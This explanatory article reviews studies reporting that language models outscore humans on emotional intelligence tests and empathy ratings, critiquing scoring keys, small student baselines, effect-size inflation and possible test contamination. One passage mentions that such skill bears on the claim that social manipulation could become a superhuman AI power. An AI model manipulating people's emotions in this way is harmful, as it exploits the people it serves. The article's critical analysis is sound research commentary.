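# Language models outscoring humans on emotional intelligence tests and empathy ratings

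## What emotional intelligence and empathy mean and how they are measured

Emotional intelligence is the ability to notice, understand and manage emotions, in oneself and in others. Empathy, which overlaps with it, means knowing, and sometimes sharing, what another person feels. Since 2023 researchers have reported that chatbots outscored people on measures of both. Ayers and colleagues found in 2023 that health professionals rated ChatGPT's replies to patients' questions on an online forum as more empathetic than physicians' replies. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reported that six language models averaged 81% on five standard tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests when psychologists first tried them out.

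Emotional intelligence tests have an answer key, while empathy ratings record how empathetic a reader found a text. A person or a chatbot could do well on one and badly on the other.

### Ability and self-report

Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed in 1990 that some people reason better about emotions than others, much as some people reason better about shapes or words. This is ability emotional intelligence, and a test of it poses problems and counts the right answers. The model behind most of the research divides those problems into four "branches", which Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (2016), in *The ability model of emotional intelligence*, set out in revised form:

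- Perceiving emotions. The test-taker looks at a photograph or a short video and names the emotion in the face.
- Using emotions to help thinking. Given someone's mood, the test-taker picks the task that person would do well. (Detailed work, on this account, goes better when one is sad than when one is happy.)
- Understanding emotions. The test-taker works out which feelings combine into a more complex one, or how a feeling will change after some event.
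- Managing emotions. The test-taker reads about people in a difficult moment and chooses the response most likely to bring about a stated emotional result.

The examples come from the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, or MSCEIT, the best-known test of the ability. The original had 141 items. Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, gave a 111-item draft of its successor to 3,000 adults in the United States and Canada, then cut the test to 83 items, partly based on their answers. The average score of a sample like that is the human norm, and later test-takers, human or otherwise, are compared with it.

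The four branches divide up the subject matter of emotional intelligence, but they are not four separate abilities. Mayer, Caruso and Salovey, who earn royalties from the MSCEIT, concede that the test data show no distinct ability for using emotions. Across 107 of the 111 draft items of the revised test, the estimated correlation between understanding and managing emotions was 0.93, so people who are good at one are usually good at the other. The branches are still useful for identifying what a result covers. All five tests in the 2025 comparison fall under understanding and managing, so the 81% doesn't measure the ability to read a face or a tone of voice.

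The other sense of "emotional intelligence" is a set of personality traits, which researchers measure by asking people about themselves. The questionnaire that accompanied the revised MSCEIT includes the statement "I am an expert at reading other people's emotions", with answers from 1 ("Not at all like me") to 5. But people judge their own ability badly. Mayer and colleagues say this is because people don't know what good reasoning about emotions looks like, and so rely on self-confidence and wishful thinking. *Lower Avoidant Coping Mediates the Relationship of Emotional Intelligence With Well-Being* describes the overlap between trait and ability measures as minimal, and cites reviews in which ability measures account for only 15% of the studies on emotional intelligence and well-being. Much of what people have heard about the benefits of emotional intelligence therefore concerns questionnaire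 scores, and does not apply to a chatbot that has done well on an ability test.

Having emotional skills does not guarantee using them, either. Ability tests measure what people can do when they try their best, which Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, contrast with how people perform from day to day. Someone can know what would comfort a colleague and still not do it. Mayer, Caruso and Salovey cite a correlation of only 0.25 between emotional intelligence and agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness. Their list of skills for managing emotions also includes managing other people's emotions "to achieve a desired outcome", without specifying who desires that outcome.

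### Who decides the right answer

Unlike the answers to an arithmetic test, the answers to a test of emotion are open to dispute, so someone has to decide which ones count as correct. The rule for deciding is called the scoring key, and it can come from majority choice, from experts or from a theory of emotion. *Putting ‘Emotional Intelligences’ in Their Place* records two main criticisms of the ability approach, one of which is that a question about emotion may not have an objectively correct answer.

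Take an invented item in the style of a situational judgement test, which describes a situation and asks which of the listed emotions or actions fits it best. A storm cancels an outdoor concert that Nadia has looked forward to for months. Nobody is to blame, and there will be no new date. Is Nadia most likely to feel anger, sadness, frustration or regret? With made-up figures for what the public and a panel of experts would choose, the marks might look like this:

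| Answer | Majority key | Expert key | Theory key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Sadness | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Frustration | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Regret | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0 |

Under the majority key, an answer earns the share of ordinary people who chose it, so "frustration" earns 0.52. The expert key in the table does the same with a panel of emotion researchers, though some tests give one point for the experts' choice and nothing for the rest. The theory key here follows appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person judges an event: whether she wanted it, what caused it, and whether she can do anything about it. A loss that nobody caused and nobody can undo points to sadness, so "frustration" earns nothing under this key, even though it was the most popular answer.

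Each scoring key has a known weakness. A majority key cannot identify someone who judges emotions more accurately than most people, although Mayer and Salovey first defended it on the ground that emotional expression evolved, so people in general should recognise it. A theory key is only as accurate as the theory behind it, and psychological theories fit the data imperfectly. An expert key largely shares the majority key's weakness on the original MSCEIT, because the experts mostly agreed with everyone else. When Fiori and colleagues compared the expert and majority keys on 729 French-speaking Belgians, the correlation between them exceeded 0.90 on 97 of the 141 items, but was negative or close to zero on 12. They also found the items too easy to separate people of high ability from one another, so a top score on that test is better evidence that someone has no serious deficit than that they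 are exceptional.

The 2025 revision tries to fix this with what Mayer and colleagues call veridical scoring. Eight psychologists scored each item using manuals that summarised the research, then debated their disagreements, and the developers dropped items that had no clear answer. An item like Nadia's concert might well have been among them. The procedure gives a clearer answer key, but it also limits the test to emotional situations on which experts can agree, which excludes many from everyday life.

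Some of the disagreement is about goals, which no panel can resolve. Fiori and colleagues describe an employee who holds back his anger when his boss criticises him. That is skilful if he wants to keep the relationship, but poor if he wants to keep his self-respect. Questions can avoid this problem by stating the intended result, as the MSCEIT's managing items do.

When a test question asks what a particular person feels, the correct answer may be unknowable. Test designers once tried asking that person, but stopped because some people react idiosyncratically and many questions have no such person to ask. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that when researchers ask a model to name someone's emotion, the "ground truth" usually consists of labels that other people supplied. Those labels can be biased, and a model that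 matched them perfectly would have learned the bias too. In a 1976 experiment that the paper describes, observers who saw the same reaction from an infant tended to call it anger if they believed the child was a boy and fear if they believed it was a girl.

### The parts of empathy

Empathy has at least four parts, and a person can have one without the others. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels and why. Affective empathy is feeling some of it too. Concern is wanting things to go better for that person and being ready to act on it. Expression is putting understanding or concern into words so that the other person can tell. In *Empathy in the Age of AI*, the paediatrician and bioethicist John Lantos gives a similar list, with "moral empathy" in place of concern. By this he means responding to how the sufferer understands their own suffering, in a way that changes what the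 listener does next.

The ability tests measure only something close to cognitive empathy. Schlegel and colleagues say the models have cognitive empathy in the sense that their answers are consistent with accurate reasoning about emotions, and that the findings do not address affective empathy.

Ratings of written replies directly measure the expression of empathy, or more exactly perceived empathy, which is how empathetic a reply seems to the reader. A patient might read, "Two weeks of waiting for that scan must have worn you out, and I'm sorry." A nurse who had been through the same wait could have written it, but so could a doctor who understood the situation and felt nothing, or a clerk pasting from a list of approved phrases. The rater sees only the words and can't tell which of them wrote it. In many of these studies, the reader is also a third-party rater, someone who judges a reply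 written to another person and doesn't share that person's worry.

This problem predates chatbots, as Lantos shows with the example of the writer Leslie Jamison, who once played patients in medical students' exams. The grading criteria rewarded shallow expressions of understanding, which felt worse to her than nothing. Elfenbein and MacCann's *A closer look at ability emotional intelligence (EI)* likewise lists expressing emotion as an ability separate from perceiving or understanding it.

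A text can still give indirect evidence of understanding. If a woman writes that her husband came home late on their anniversary with no gift, and that he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife, a reply that points out the contrast is better evidence of understanding than a stock phrase. Concern is harder to infer. Lantos concludes that language models express empathy fluently but without moral engagement. He may be right, but his argument rests on his view of what a machine is, and the ratings could not confirm or refute it.

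### Language models and post-training

A language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text. In the first stage of training, the program repeatedly guesses the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve its guesses. The passages include a large share of what people have written, including novels, advice columns, psychology textbooks and forum arguments. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, describe the result as a system that can answer questions, summarise texts and hold conversations. But a model that has only completed this first stage is poor at conversation, because it continues a question the way similar texts do, which may be with more questions.

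Post-training turns a language model into a chatbot. Developers show the model examples of good answers. Then they have people or another model judge which of two answers is better, and adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. When people make the judgements, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who picks the nicer of two answers during training is doing nearly the same job as someone who rates replies for empathy in a study, so a high empathy rating may partly show that post-training produced the kind of answers it rewarded.

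### Three readings of the results

One interpretation of the headline results is that models have real social skill, meaning they can work out what people feel and choose a response that helps, whether or not they feel anything themselves. If so, their scores should hold up on newly written items and on questions without listed answers. They should also do well in live conversation, where people leave out important details and change their minds, and the people they talk to should be better off for it. This interpretation bears most directly on the claim that social manipulation could become a superhuman power of AI systems.

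Perceived warmth is a rival explanation for the empathy ratings specifically. The models' replies may score well because they have features that readers associate with care, such as naming the feeling, validating it and taking time over the answer. If so, adding those features to a doctor's curt reply should close much of the gap in ratings, even though the doctor understands the patient no better, and a warm reply that misses the point should still score well.

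The test results may show only that the models are good at tests. The models were trained on a great deal of writing about emotion, possibly including published test items, and the answer keys reflect what experts, textbooks or most people would say. If so, high scores on familiar multiple-choice formats are unsurprising. The scores should drop when the items are new or the format changes, and they should be a poor guide to how a model handles a conversation.

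These explanations can all be partly true, since warmth could explain the ratings while test-taking explains the scores. Only real skill would explain both by itself. If the models have it, those best at answering questions about emotion should also be among the best at talking to people. The evidence so far does not fit this well. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2025 on questions with right answers and also compared their conversational replies head to head. GPT-5 came second on the Chinese questions but last in the Chinese conversations. Five models beat Kimi-K2 on the English questions, but it came first in the English conversations.

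Lv and colleagues conclude that emotional skill in these models consists of separate abilities, which is one possible explanation. But the conversation scores are also preferences between texts, and GPT-5's replies tended to give a short acknowledgement followed by a list of solutions. The judges may have marked the replies down for a lack of understanding, or only for their brisk manner.

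## How language models score on emotional intelligence tests

### Early results

In January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Elyoseph, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave it the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale (LEAS) for their paper *ChatGPT outperforms humans in emotional awareness evaluations* (2023). The test consists of 20 short scenes with no answer choices. In one scene, a boss praises your work, and you write how you and the boss would each feel. A scorer awards up to 5 points for how finely you separate the emotions. An answer about bodily sensations earns little, and full marks require a different blend of feelings for each person.

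ChatGPT scored 85 out of 100 in January and 98 in February. In an earlier French sample of 750 people, men had averaged 56 and women 59. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* used the same scale and French norms, and ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard each scored 97. These scores were already too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between good models.

LEAS scores depend on thoroughness as well as insight. A person who writes "I'd be pleased, and so would my boss" may know that relief and gratitude are also involved, but gets no points for feelings they don't mention. ChatGPT left out very little. Its February answer about the boss listed pride, validation, relief, motivation and confidence for the employee alone. The scoring manual has no list of right answers, so Elyoseph and colleagues also asked two licensed psychologists whether the emotions fitted the scenes,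 and their ratings averaged 9.8 out of 10. ChatGPT then scored 24 out of 25 on five scenes that the researchers had just made up, so it probably wasn't reciting answers from its training data.

The LEAS measures people's awareness of their own feelings as well as other people's. Elyoseph and colleagues believed that ChatGPT has no feelings to report, so they changed "you" to "human" in the test, and ChatGPT described the feelings of two other people instead.

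Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models*, wrote a test of their own with 40 stories, the Situational Evaluation of Complex Emotional Understanding (SECEU). Each story comes with four emotions, and the test-taker divides 10 points among them. The correct answer is the average answer of 541 university students, and the score is the distance from it:

distance = √[(a₁ − m₁)² + (a₂ − m₂)² + (a₃ − m₃)² + (a₄ − m₄)²]

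Here each *a* is the number of points the test-taker gave to an emotion, and each *m* is the students' average for that emotion. In one story, a model aeroplane falls after a minute in the air, and the woman who built it finds a part she could improve. The first row below shows the students' averages for this story, and the other two rows show invented answers.

| Answer | Expectant | Excited | Joyful | Frustrated | Distance |
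|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' average | 3.56 | 3.09 | 1.78 | 1.57 | 0 |
| Mostly frustrated | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5.20 |
| Even split | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.69 |

Over the whole test, the students' distances averaged 2.79 and GPT-4's averaged 1.89. Wang and colleagues converted GPT-4's result into an "emotional quotient" of 117, on a scale where the average student scores 100, which put it above 89% of the students. The other models that finished the test scored between 83 and 114, and three couldn't finish it. Wang and colleagues kept only each model's best result across different prompts, which inflates the models' scores.

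The last row of the table shows a bigger problem. Someone who splits the points evenly without reading the story gets closer to the "right" answer than the average student usually does, and closer than GPT-4 does on average. An even split also gives a distance of 1.12 on the other item that the paper prints, about a woman with a tumour that doctors probably cannot cure. These are only two of the forty items, but a key made of averages will tend to favour cautious, middling answers, so GPT-4's EQ of 117 is weak evidence that it understood the stories better than the students did.

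Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported a contrary result in *EmoBench*. They argued that existing tests were too easy for language models, because a model can answer many questions correctly from general patterns, such as that people who lose things are sad, without using the details about the person in the story. They wrote 400 multiple-choice questions, in English and Chinese, designed so that relying on such patterns would lead to wrong answers. In one, a teacher gives F as the highest mark, because he says it stands for "Full", and a student has just received an F. The student should feel pride, but the models tended to choose disappointment. In another, a woman who has long been looking for work gets an offer and bursts into tears just as her mother walks in. The mother would be nervous because she doesn't know about the offer, but the models tended to choose delight.

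Half of the questions test understanding of emotions, and a model must name both the emotion and its cause to get one right. GPT-4 got 60% of these right in English. The other half ask what to do or say in an emotional dilemma, and GPT-4 got 76% of those right. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original free ChatGPT, got 33% and 61%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made little difference and often lowered the smaller models' scores.

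People did better than every model on both halves, although GPT-4 came close to the human average on the dilemmas. But the human sample was small. Sabour and colleagues recruited 48 people and split them equally between the two languages and the two halves of the test, so each group had 12 people and saw a sample of 30 questions. Some of the answers are also a matter of taste. When a friend jokes that Peter is the reason their group keeps losing at video games, the best reply in the answer key is a joke in return. The models chose to apologise and promise to practise, which is a bit stiff but not obviously a failure to understand the friend.

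### Six models on five standard tests

The comparison in Schlegel and colleagues has a clear advantage over these earlier ones because psychologists had developed all five tests for people, and had published human averages for each, before anyone gave them to a chatbot. All five describe situations in words and list the possible answers.

- The Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) has 44 items. Someone is in a difficult situation, and the test-taker picks the most effective of four actions. Experts set the key.
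- The Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) has 42 items, most of which ask what a person is likely to feel. An unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, for example, and the options are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The key comes from appraisal theory, which points to relief when something unwanted goes away.
- GEMOK-Blends, part of the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test, has 20 longer stories in which a person feels two emotions at once or in succession. The stories describe thoughts, bodily reactions and behaviour, and the test-taker works out which pair of emotions they add up to.
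- GECo Regulation, from the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, has 28 situations at work. The test-taker picks two of four thoughts. Two are helpful, such as putting the problem into perspective, and two are unhelpful, such as blaming oneself.
- GECo Management, from the same test, has 20 situations in which a colleague or client is upset. The five options represent five ways of handling a conflict: giving way, collaborating, compromising, competing and avoiding.

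AlphaGalileo's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, a press release about the study, gives an example of an item in which the test-taker chooses an action. A colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is being praised for it. Michael could argue with the colleague, talk to his superior, resent it in silence or steal an idea back. The correct answer is to talk to his superior.

In December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers gave these tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations and with the original instructions, because a model's answer to the same question can vary. The ten scores usually differed by only a few percentage points. The table breaks down the models' average of 81% and the human norm of 56% by test. The guessing column shows the average score from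 answering at random.

| Test | Guessing | Human norm | Average of six models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 25% | 52% | 78% | 75% (ChatGPT-4, Claude) | 83% (ChatGPT-o1) |
| STEU | 20% | 60% | 78% | 72% (ChatGPT-4) | 85% (ChatGPT-o1) |
| GEMOK-Blends | 20% | 67% | 85% | 80% (ChatGPT-4) | 90% (DeepSeek) |
| GECo Regulation | 50% | 56% | 86% | 78% (Gemini) | 92% (Copilot) |
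| GECo Management | 20% | 45% | 75% | 67% (Gemini) | 85% (DeepSeek) |

Even the lowest-scoring model beat the human norm on every test. Overall, all six models scored more than one standard deviation above the human average, and ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 scored more than two above. (Standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) The human scores come from earlier studies of students, university staff and online workers. The press release incorrectly states that people took the tests "in parallel". The size of the gap depends on which human scores are used as the baseline.

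The gap also varies by type of test. It is 18 points on both tests of understanding emotions and 26 to 30 points on the three tests of managing them. The wider gap on managing emotions may partly reflect how the questions are worded, and not only how well the models know what to do about a feeling. The two widest gaps are on the GECo tests, where test-takers choose what they *would* think or do, while on the STEM they choose what would be most effective.

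GECo Regulation shows why this wording could matter. Choosing one helpful thought and one unhelpful one earns half a point, so guessing gives an average of 50%, and the human norm was only 56%. It is hard to believe that university students and staff can barely tell a helpful thought from an unhelpful one. In one item, your boss ignores a project you've just finished successfully and complains that you neglected the others. One option is that he is always unfair to you and you should consider quitting. Plenty of people would think that while knowing it does them no good, and those who answered honestly lost marks. A chatbot has no experience of its own at work to report, and can pick the two thoughts that a self-help book would recommend. So some of the 30-point gap probably reflects how people read the question.

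GECo Management is better evidence of the models' ability. Each of the five ways of handling a conflict is the correct answer in exactly four of the 20 items, so a model that always chose the same one, such as giving way or collaborating, would score 20%. The models scored 75%, so they must have used details of the situation to decide when to give way and when to stand firm, or at least to predict what conflict-management theory recommends.

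### Where the models agree, and with whom

Schlegel and colleagues also looked at which items the models got right. The six models agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean that their scores matched on every item. This agreement makes it unlikely that the results are a fluke, but it also means that the six results are not independent evidence. The models come from different companies, yet they learned from much of the same kind of text and usually got the same items wrong.

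The models' pattern of right and wrong answers resembled people's less closely. The correlation between the share of people and the share of models who got an item right was 0.46. Items that people found easy tended to be easy for the models, but squaring the correlation shows that human difficulty accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how the models did. (Both figures rest on 105 items, though the full tests have 154. The number matches the total when short forms of the STEM and STEU replace the full versions.)

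Schlegel and colleagues suggest that people and models may use cues in the text similarly. That is possible, but a correlation of this size is limited evidence for it. An item can be hard for both because its story is vague or its answer key is doubtful, even if people and models reason differently.

Wang and colleagues had tried a similar comparison on the SECEU, with messier results. They measured how closely each model's pattern of better and worse answers followed the typical human pattern. GPT-4's correlation was 0.28, a little higher than the average student's 0.20. Vicuna, an open model with an above-average EQ of 105, had a correlation of about zero. Koala, which had the lowest EQ of any model that finished the test, matched the human pattern better than 93% of people did. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that some models reach human-level scores in a different way than people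 do. But even the students' answers followed the typical pattern only weakly, so it's hard to put much weight on any one model's correlation.

### Tests that ChatGPT-4 wrote

In the second half of their study, Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. They considered this harder than taking the tests, since a model that can pick the right option out of four may not be able to invent a situation, a correct answer and three tempting wrong ones.

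The researchers told ChatGPT-4 the correct answers to any original test items it had gotten wrong. Then they asked it for a new set of items with correct answers, aiming to use a single prompt. They revised the prompts until the output met the formal requirements of each test, such as having one option for each way of handling a conflict. This produced 105 new scenarios.

To check whether ChatGPT-4 had only changed the names, the researchers paid 434 people to rate how similar the new scenarios were to the old ones, on a scale from 1 to 7, across 3,174 pairs. For 88% of the new scenarios, no original reached a rating of 5, so most of the material was new, at least in its settings and details. Some of the remaining 13 were fairly close to an original. For example, the original STEM has a woman with a phobia of flying who has to fly to a job, and the new one has a woman who is anxious about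 flying and has a trip coming up.

Then 467 people in Britain and the United States took the tests in five groups of 90 to 97. Each group took the original and new versions of one test in random order, without knowing that a chatbot had written one of them.

| Test | People's score, original | People's score, ChatGPT-4 version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM (short form) | 69% | 93% | +24 |
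| STEU (short form) | 63% | 62% | −1 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 68% | 47% | −21 |
| GECo Regulation | 54% | 65% | +11 |
| GECo Management | 54% | 49% | −5 |
| All five pooled | 62% | 63% | +1 |

The headline finding was that the old and new tests were statistically equivalent in difficulty. This is true of the pooled result in the last row, where the gap was about 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers had decided in advance that a gap smaller than 0.2 would be too small to matter. But the pooled gap is small because the new STEM was far too easy to match the original and the new GEMOK-Blends far too hard, and the two differences roughly cancel out. On four of the five tests, the difference between the versions was statistically significant.

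A test on which people average 93% does little to distinguish between them. The new GEMOK-Blends has a different possible problem, which is that its answer key may be wrong. ChatGPT-4 wrote the key as well as the stories, and fewer than half of people's answers matched it. The mistakes could have been people's, but the ratings hint that they were ChatGPT-4's. People rated the new stories 74 out of 100 for clarity, compared with 86 for the originals, and found them less realistic. On several items, hardly anyone chose the answer that ChatGPT-4 had marked as correct. People should be able to recognise the answer to a good hard question once they've seen it, and these results don't show that they could do so for the new items.

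A test's items should also be consistent, so that someone who does well on one tends to do well on others. The usual measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as consistency increases. On the STEU, it fell from an already poor 0.41 for the original to 0.11 for the new version, even though people's average scores were almost identical. On GECo Regulation, it rose from 0.76 to 0.94.

The new tests measured something related to what the originals measure. People's scores on the new and original versions had an average correlation of 0.46, ranging from 0.27 for GEMOK-Blends to 0.74 for GECo Regulation. The new tests correlated somewhat less with a separate emotional intelligence test than the originals did (0.24 against 0.32), and people found their scenarios slightly less varied. People rated the new versions as clearer than the originals for all five tests except GEMOK-Blends.

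In the press release, Schlegel calls the new tests "as reliable, clear and realistic as the original tests", but in the paper the researchers could establish equivalence only for difficulty. The other average differences were small, though the study couldn't rule out that some of them matter. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT-4 can write a first draft of a test, which people then have to try out and correct. That seems right, and producing such a draft from a few prompts is still a considerable achievement, since test developers normally start by collecting emotional situations through interviews.

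Schlegel and colleagues claim only that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge of emotions, and they call the process that produces those answers a black box. They also note that the test scenarios were tidy and self-contained, unlike most conversations, and that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland, so an answer scored as correct might be poor advice elsewhere. The scores are compatible with Mortillaro's stronger claim, in AlphaGalileo's release, that the models understand emotions and grasp what it means to behave with emotional intelligence, but they don't establish it.

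### Newer models

The six models in that study are now old, and most tests that developers use for newer ones work differently. The best known is EQ-Bench, which has changed a great deal since its first version. According to *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests for language models, that version had 60 questions in English and resembled the SECEU. A model read a dialogue and rated how strongly a character felt each of several emotions, from 0 to 10. EQ-Bench's developers replaced the crowd's average with reference answers chosen by experts, and dropped the rule that the points must add up to a fixed total. Both changes help with the problem of the even split, since a model no longer earns credit for answering close to the crowd's average.

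In the third version, models take part in role-plays over several turns, set in what Lv and colleagues describe as challenging contexts, such as relationship conflicts and workplace mediation. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judges the models' performances by comparing them in pairs, without an answer key. The results go into an Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which beating a strong opponent raises a player's rating more than beating a weak one. The site also profiles each model on traits such as warmth, assertiveness, compliance and moralising.

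EQ-Bench's role-plays are closer to what people mean by emotional intelligence than a multiple-choice test is, because the model has to write its own replies. But Elo ratings only compare models with one another. No humans are rated, so the top model on EQ-Bench could be better or worse than an average human friend. The ranking also depends on what the judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scores highly. That model dates from early 2025, and if a newer model responds to something in a role-play that the judge misses, it may get no credit.

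AttuneBench, a benchmark from 2026, has models assess real conversations and compares their assessments with those of the participants. Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench* argues that outside raters and judge models are poor substitutes for the participants, because only the person in a conversation knows what they felt and what sort of reply they wanted. A model from the French company Mistral did about as well as chance at judging the quality of a conversation.

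The models also draft their own reply at every turn, and AttuneBench does use a judge to score these replies. The two parts can give very different results. Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best at assessing conversations as a whole, but its own replies scored lowest, 9 points below those of the next-worst model. Lv and colleagues found a similar difference between GPT-5's test answers and its conversations.

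AttuneBench scores models against the participants' own answers and has no human baseline, so it can't show whether the models do better or worse than another person would. A fairly simple way to find out would be to have other people read the same conversations and guess what the participants felt. They might not do very well either, since they would be reading strangers' messages without hearing their tone of voice.

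Nobody appears to have published a comparison between a current frontier model and human norms on a standard emotional intelligence test, so the claim that language models outscore people still rests mainly on models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models would probably do at least as well on average, but they might not improve on every test. Schlegel and colleagues tested six models, and ChatGPT-o1 beat the older ChatGPT-4 on four of the five tests but scored lower on the fifth, GECo Management (74% against 82%).

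## What a high test score shows

The published comparison, 81% for the models and 56% for people, probably overstates the models' lead. Most of the people were students, and one of the five human averages almost certainly uses a different scoring rule from the models' scores. Correcting for this narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The remaining gap is harder to interpret, because a score that is good evidence of skill in a person may be poor evidence of it in a program.

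### The human baseline

The five human averages come from only three groups. MacCann and Roberts (2008) introduced the STEM and the STEU in *New Paradigms for Assessing Emotional Intelligence* and tested them on psychology students in Australia. The STEU average comes from 200 of these students, and the STEM average from 112 of those 200. Another 149 undergraduates and university staff took both GECo tests, and 180 online workers took GEMOK-Blends. So four of the five averages describe people mostly in their early twenties.

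The makeup of these groups matters more than their small size. With 200 people and a standard deviation of 13 points, the STEU average is accurate to within about 2 points, and even the least certain average, for GECo Management, is accurate to within 3. Testing thousands more students would barely change these averages, but testing older people might change them more.

When Schlegel and colleagues compared the original tests with ChatGPT-4's versions, they tested an older group of 467 native English speakers, who were in their late thirties on average and were paid about £9 an hour to take part. The researchers excluded the few who rushed, failed both attention checks or scored extremely low. The rest averaged 62% on the original tests, which reduces the models' lead from 25 percentage points to 19.

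This comparison also has flaws. The participants took short forms of the STEM and STEU, while the models took the full tests. Women, who tend to score higher on the STEM, made up 76% of the group that took it. Austin (2010), in *Measurement of ability emotional intelligence*, found that female students in Britain outscored male students by 0.59 standard deviations. A difference of that size would raise this group's average about 2 points above that of an evenly split group.

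The higher human average comes almost entirely from two tests. The paid participants beat the norm by 17 points on the STEM and by 9 on GECo Management, and scored within 3 points of it on the others. The gap on the STEM is suspiciously large, probably because the two human scores don't measure the same thing.

Researchers can score the STEM by giving one point for the experts' favourite answer, or by giving partial credit equal to the share of 12 experts who chose each answer. MacCann and Roberts published these shares next to the items in *Supplemental Material for New Paradigms for Assessing Emotional Intelligence*. For example, when Surbhi starts a job where nobody is friendly, making an effort to talk to people earns 0.83 and concentrating on his work earns 0.17. Because the experts seldom all agreed, someone who picked their favourite answer on all 44 items would get the highest possible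 partial-credit score, an average of 0.73 per item.

All six models scored between 0.75 and 0.83, so the researchers must have marked them right or wrong. But the human norm of 0.52 is almost certainly a weighted score, because its standard deviation of 0.07 is too small for right-or-wrong marking. On a test with right and wrong answers, Cronbach's alpha is

α = k/(k − 1) × [1 − Σp(1 − p)/s²]

Here *k* is the number of items, *p* is the share of people who get an item right, and *s* is the standard deviation of the number of right answers. Austin gives the STEM's alpha in the two original studies as 0.68 and 0.61. With 44 items, an alpha of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.07 × 44 ≈ 3.1 answers, *p*(1 − *p*) has to average about 0.07. A typical item would then be one that either 92% or 8% of people got right. For the average score to be 52%, nearly everyone would have to get the same half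 of the items right and the other half wrong. The lower alpha gives almost the same result. The STEU looks much more ordinary by the same calculation, with about a third or two thirds of people getting a typical item right.

If 0.52 is a weighted score, the students earned 0.52 out of a possible 0.73. That includes some partial credit for second-best answers, so they probably got about 60% to 68% of the items right, close to the paid participants' 69% on the short form. The models' lead on the STEM would then be 10 to 18 points instead of 26, and the human norm across all five tests would be 58% or 59%.

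### Six models counted as sixty test-takers

Schlegel and colleagues also report the models' lead as standardized mean differences, which range from 1.1 on GEMOK-Blends to 4.1 on the STEM. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. But the researchers counted each model's ten runs as ten separate test-takers, so the STEM comparison is between 112 students and 60 runs of six models. They had preregistered a smaller study, in which ChatGPT-4 would take each test once.

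Testing one model ten times is different from testing ten people. DeepSeek V3, for example, got the same score on GEMOK-Blends every time, to two decimal places. More runs give a better estimate of how that model does on that test, but they don't add evidence about language models in general.

The extra runs also inflate *d*. The formula divides the gap by a spread pooled from both groups, and the near-identical runs shrink that spread. On the STEU, the published *d* is 1.54. If the researchers had run each model 100 times and found the same averages and spreads, *d* would have been about 2.3.

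A better comparison ranks the average model among people, using only the spread of human scores. On the STEU, the average model scored (0.78 − 0.60)/0.13 = 1.4 standard deviations above the human average. If human scores follow a normal distribution, that is higher than 92% of people.

| Test | Published *d* | Average model's rank in the norm sample | Average model's rank among paid participants |
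|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 4.1 | Not comparable | Above 74% (short form) |
| STEU | 1.5 | Above 92% | Above 88% (short form) |
| GEMOK-Blends | 1.1 | Above 84% | Above 89% |
| GECo Regulation | 3.1 | Above 99% | Above 99% |
| GECo Management | 1.9 | Above 95% | Above 92% |

These results are good but mostly not superhuman. About 23 of the 90 paid participants who took the STEM would have beaten the average model, as would about 8 of the 97 who took GECo Management. The exception is GECo Regulation, where people may have lost marks for honestly reporting unhelpful thoughts.

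The ranks are approximate, especially for the short forms, but the models clearly score higher than the average person. Even on the STEM, the lowest model score (75%) is above the corrected norm.

A high rank on one of these tests is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the tests are not very consistent. Among the paid participants, the short STEU had an alpha of only 0.41. Someone who scored 1.2 standard deviations above average on it would be expected to score only about 0.5 above average on another test of the same kind, because part of the first score was luck. Austin removed the 12 items from the full STEU that fitted worst with the rest, but alpha rose only from 0.48 to 0.58. The study didn't give the models a parallel test, so we don't know how far their scores would fall on one.

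### Questions and answers on the open web

The models may have seen some of the tests during training. Schlegel and colleagues link to the complete item lists for the STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends. The supplement to MacCann and Roberts's article gives the correct answers to the STEU and the experts' choices for the STEM. EdInstruments, an online catalogue of tests, describes the STEM as open-source. In 2010, Austin counted this openness as an advantage over the commercial MSCEIT, because any researcher could check the scoring and improve the items. It also put the questions and answers where companies collect training data.

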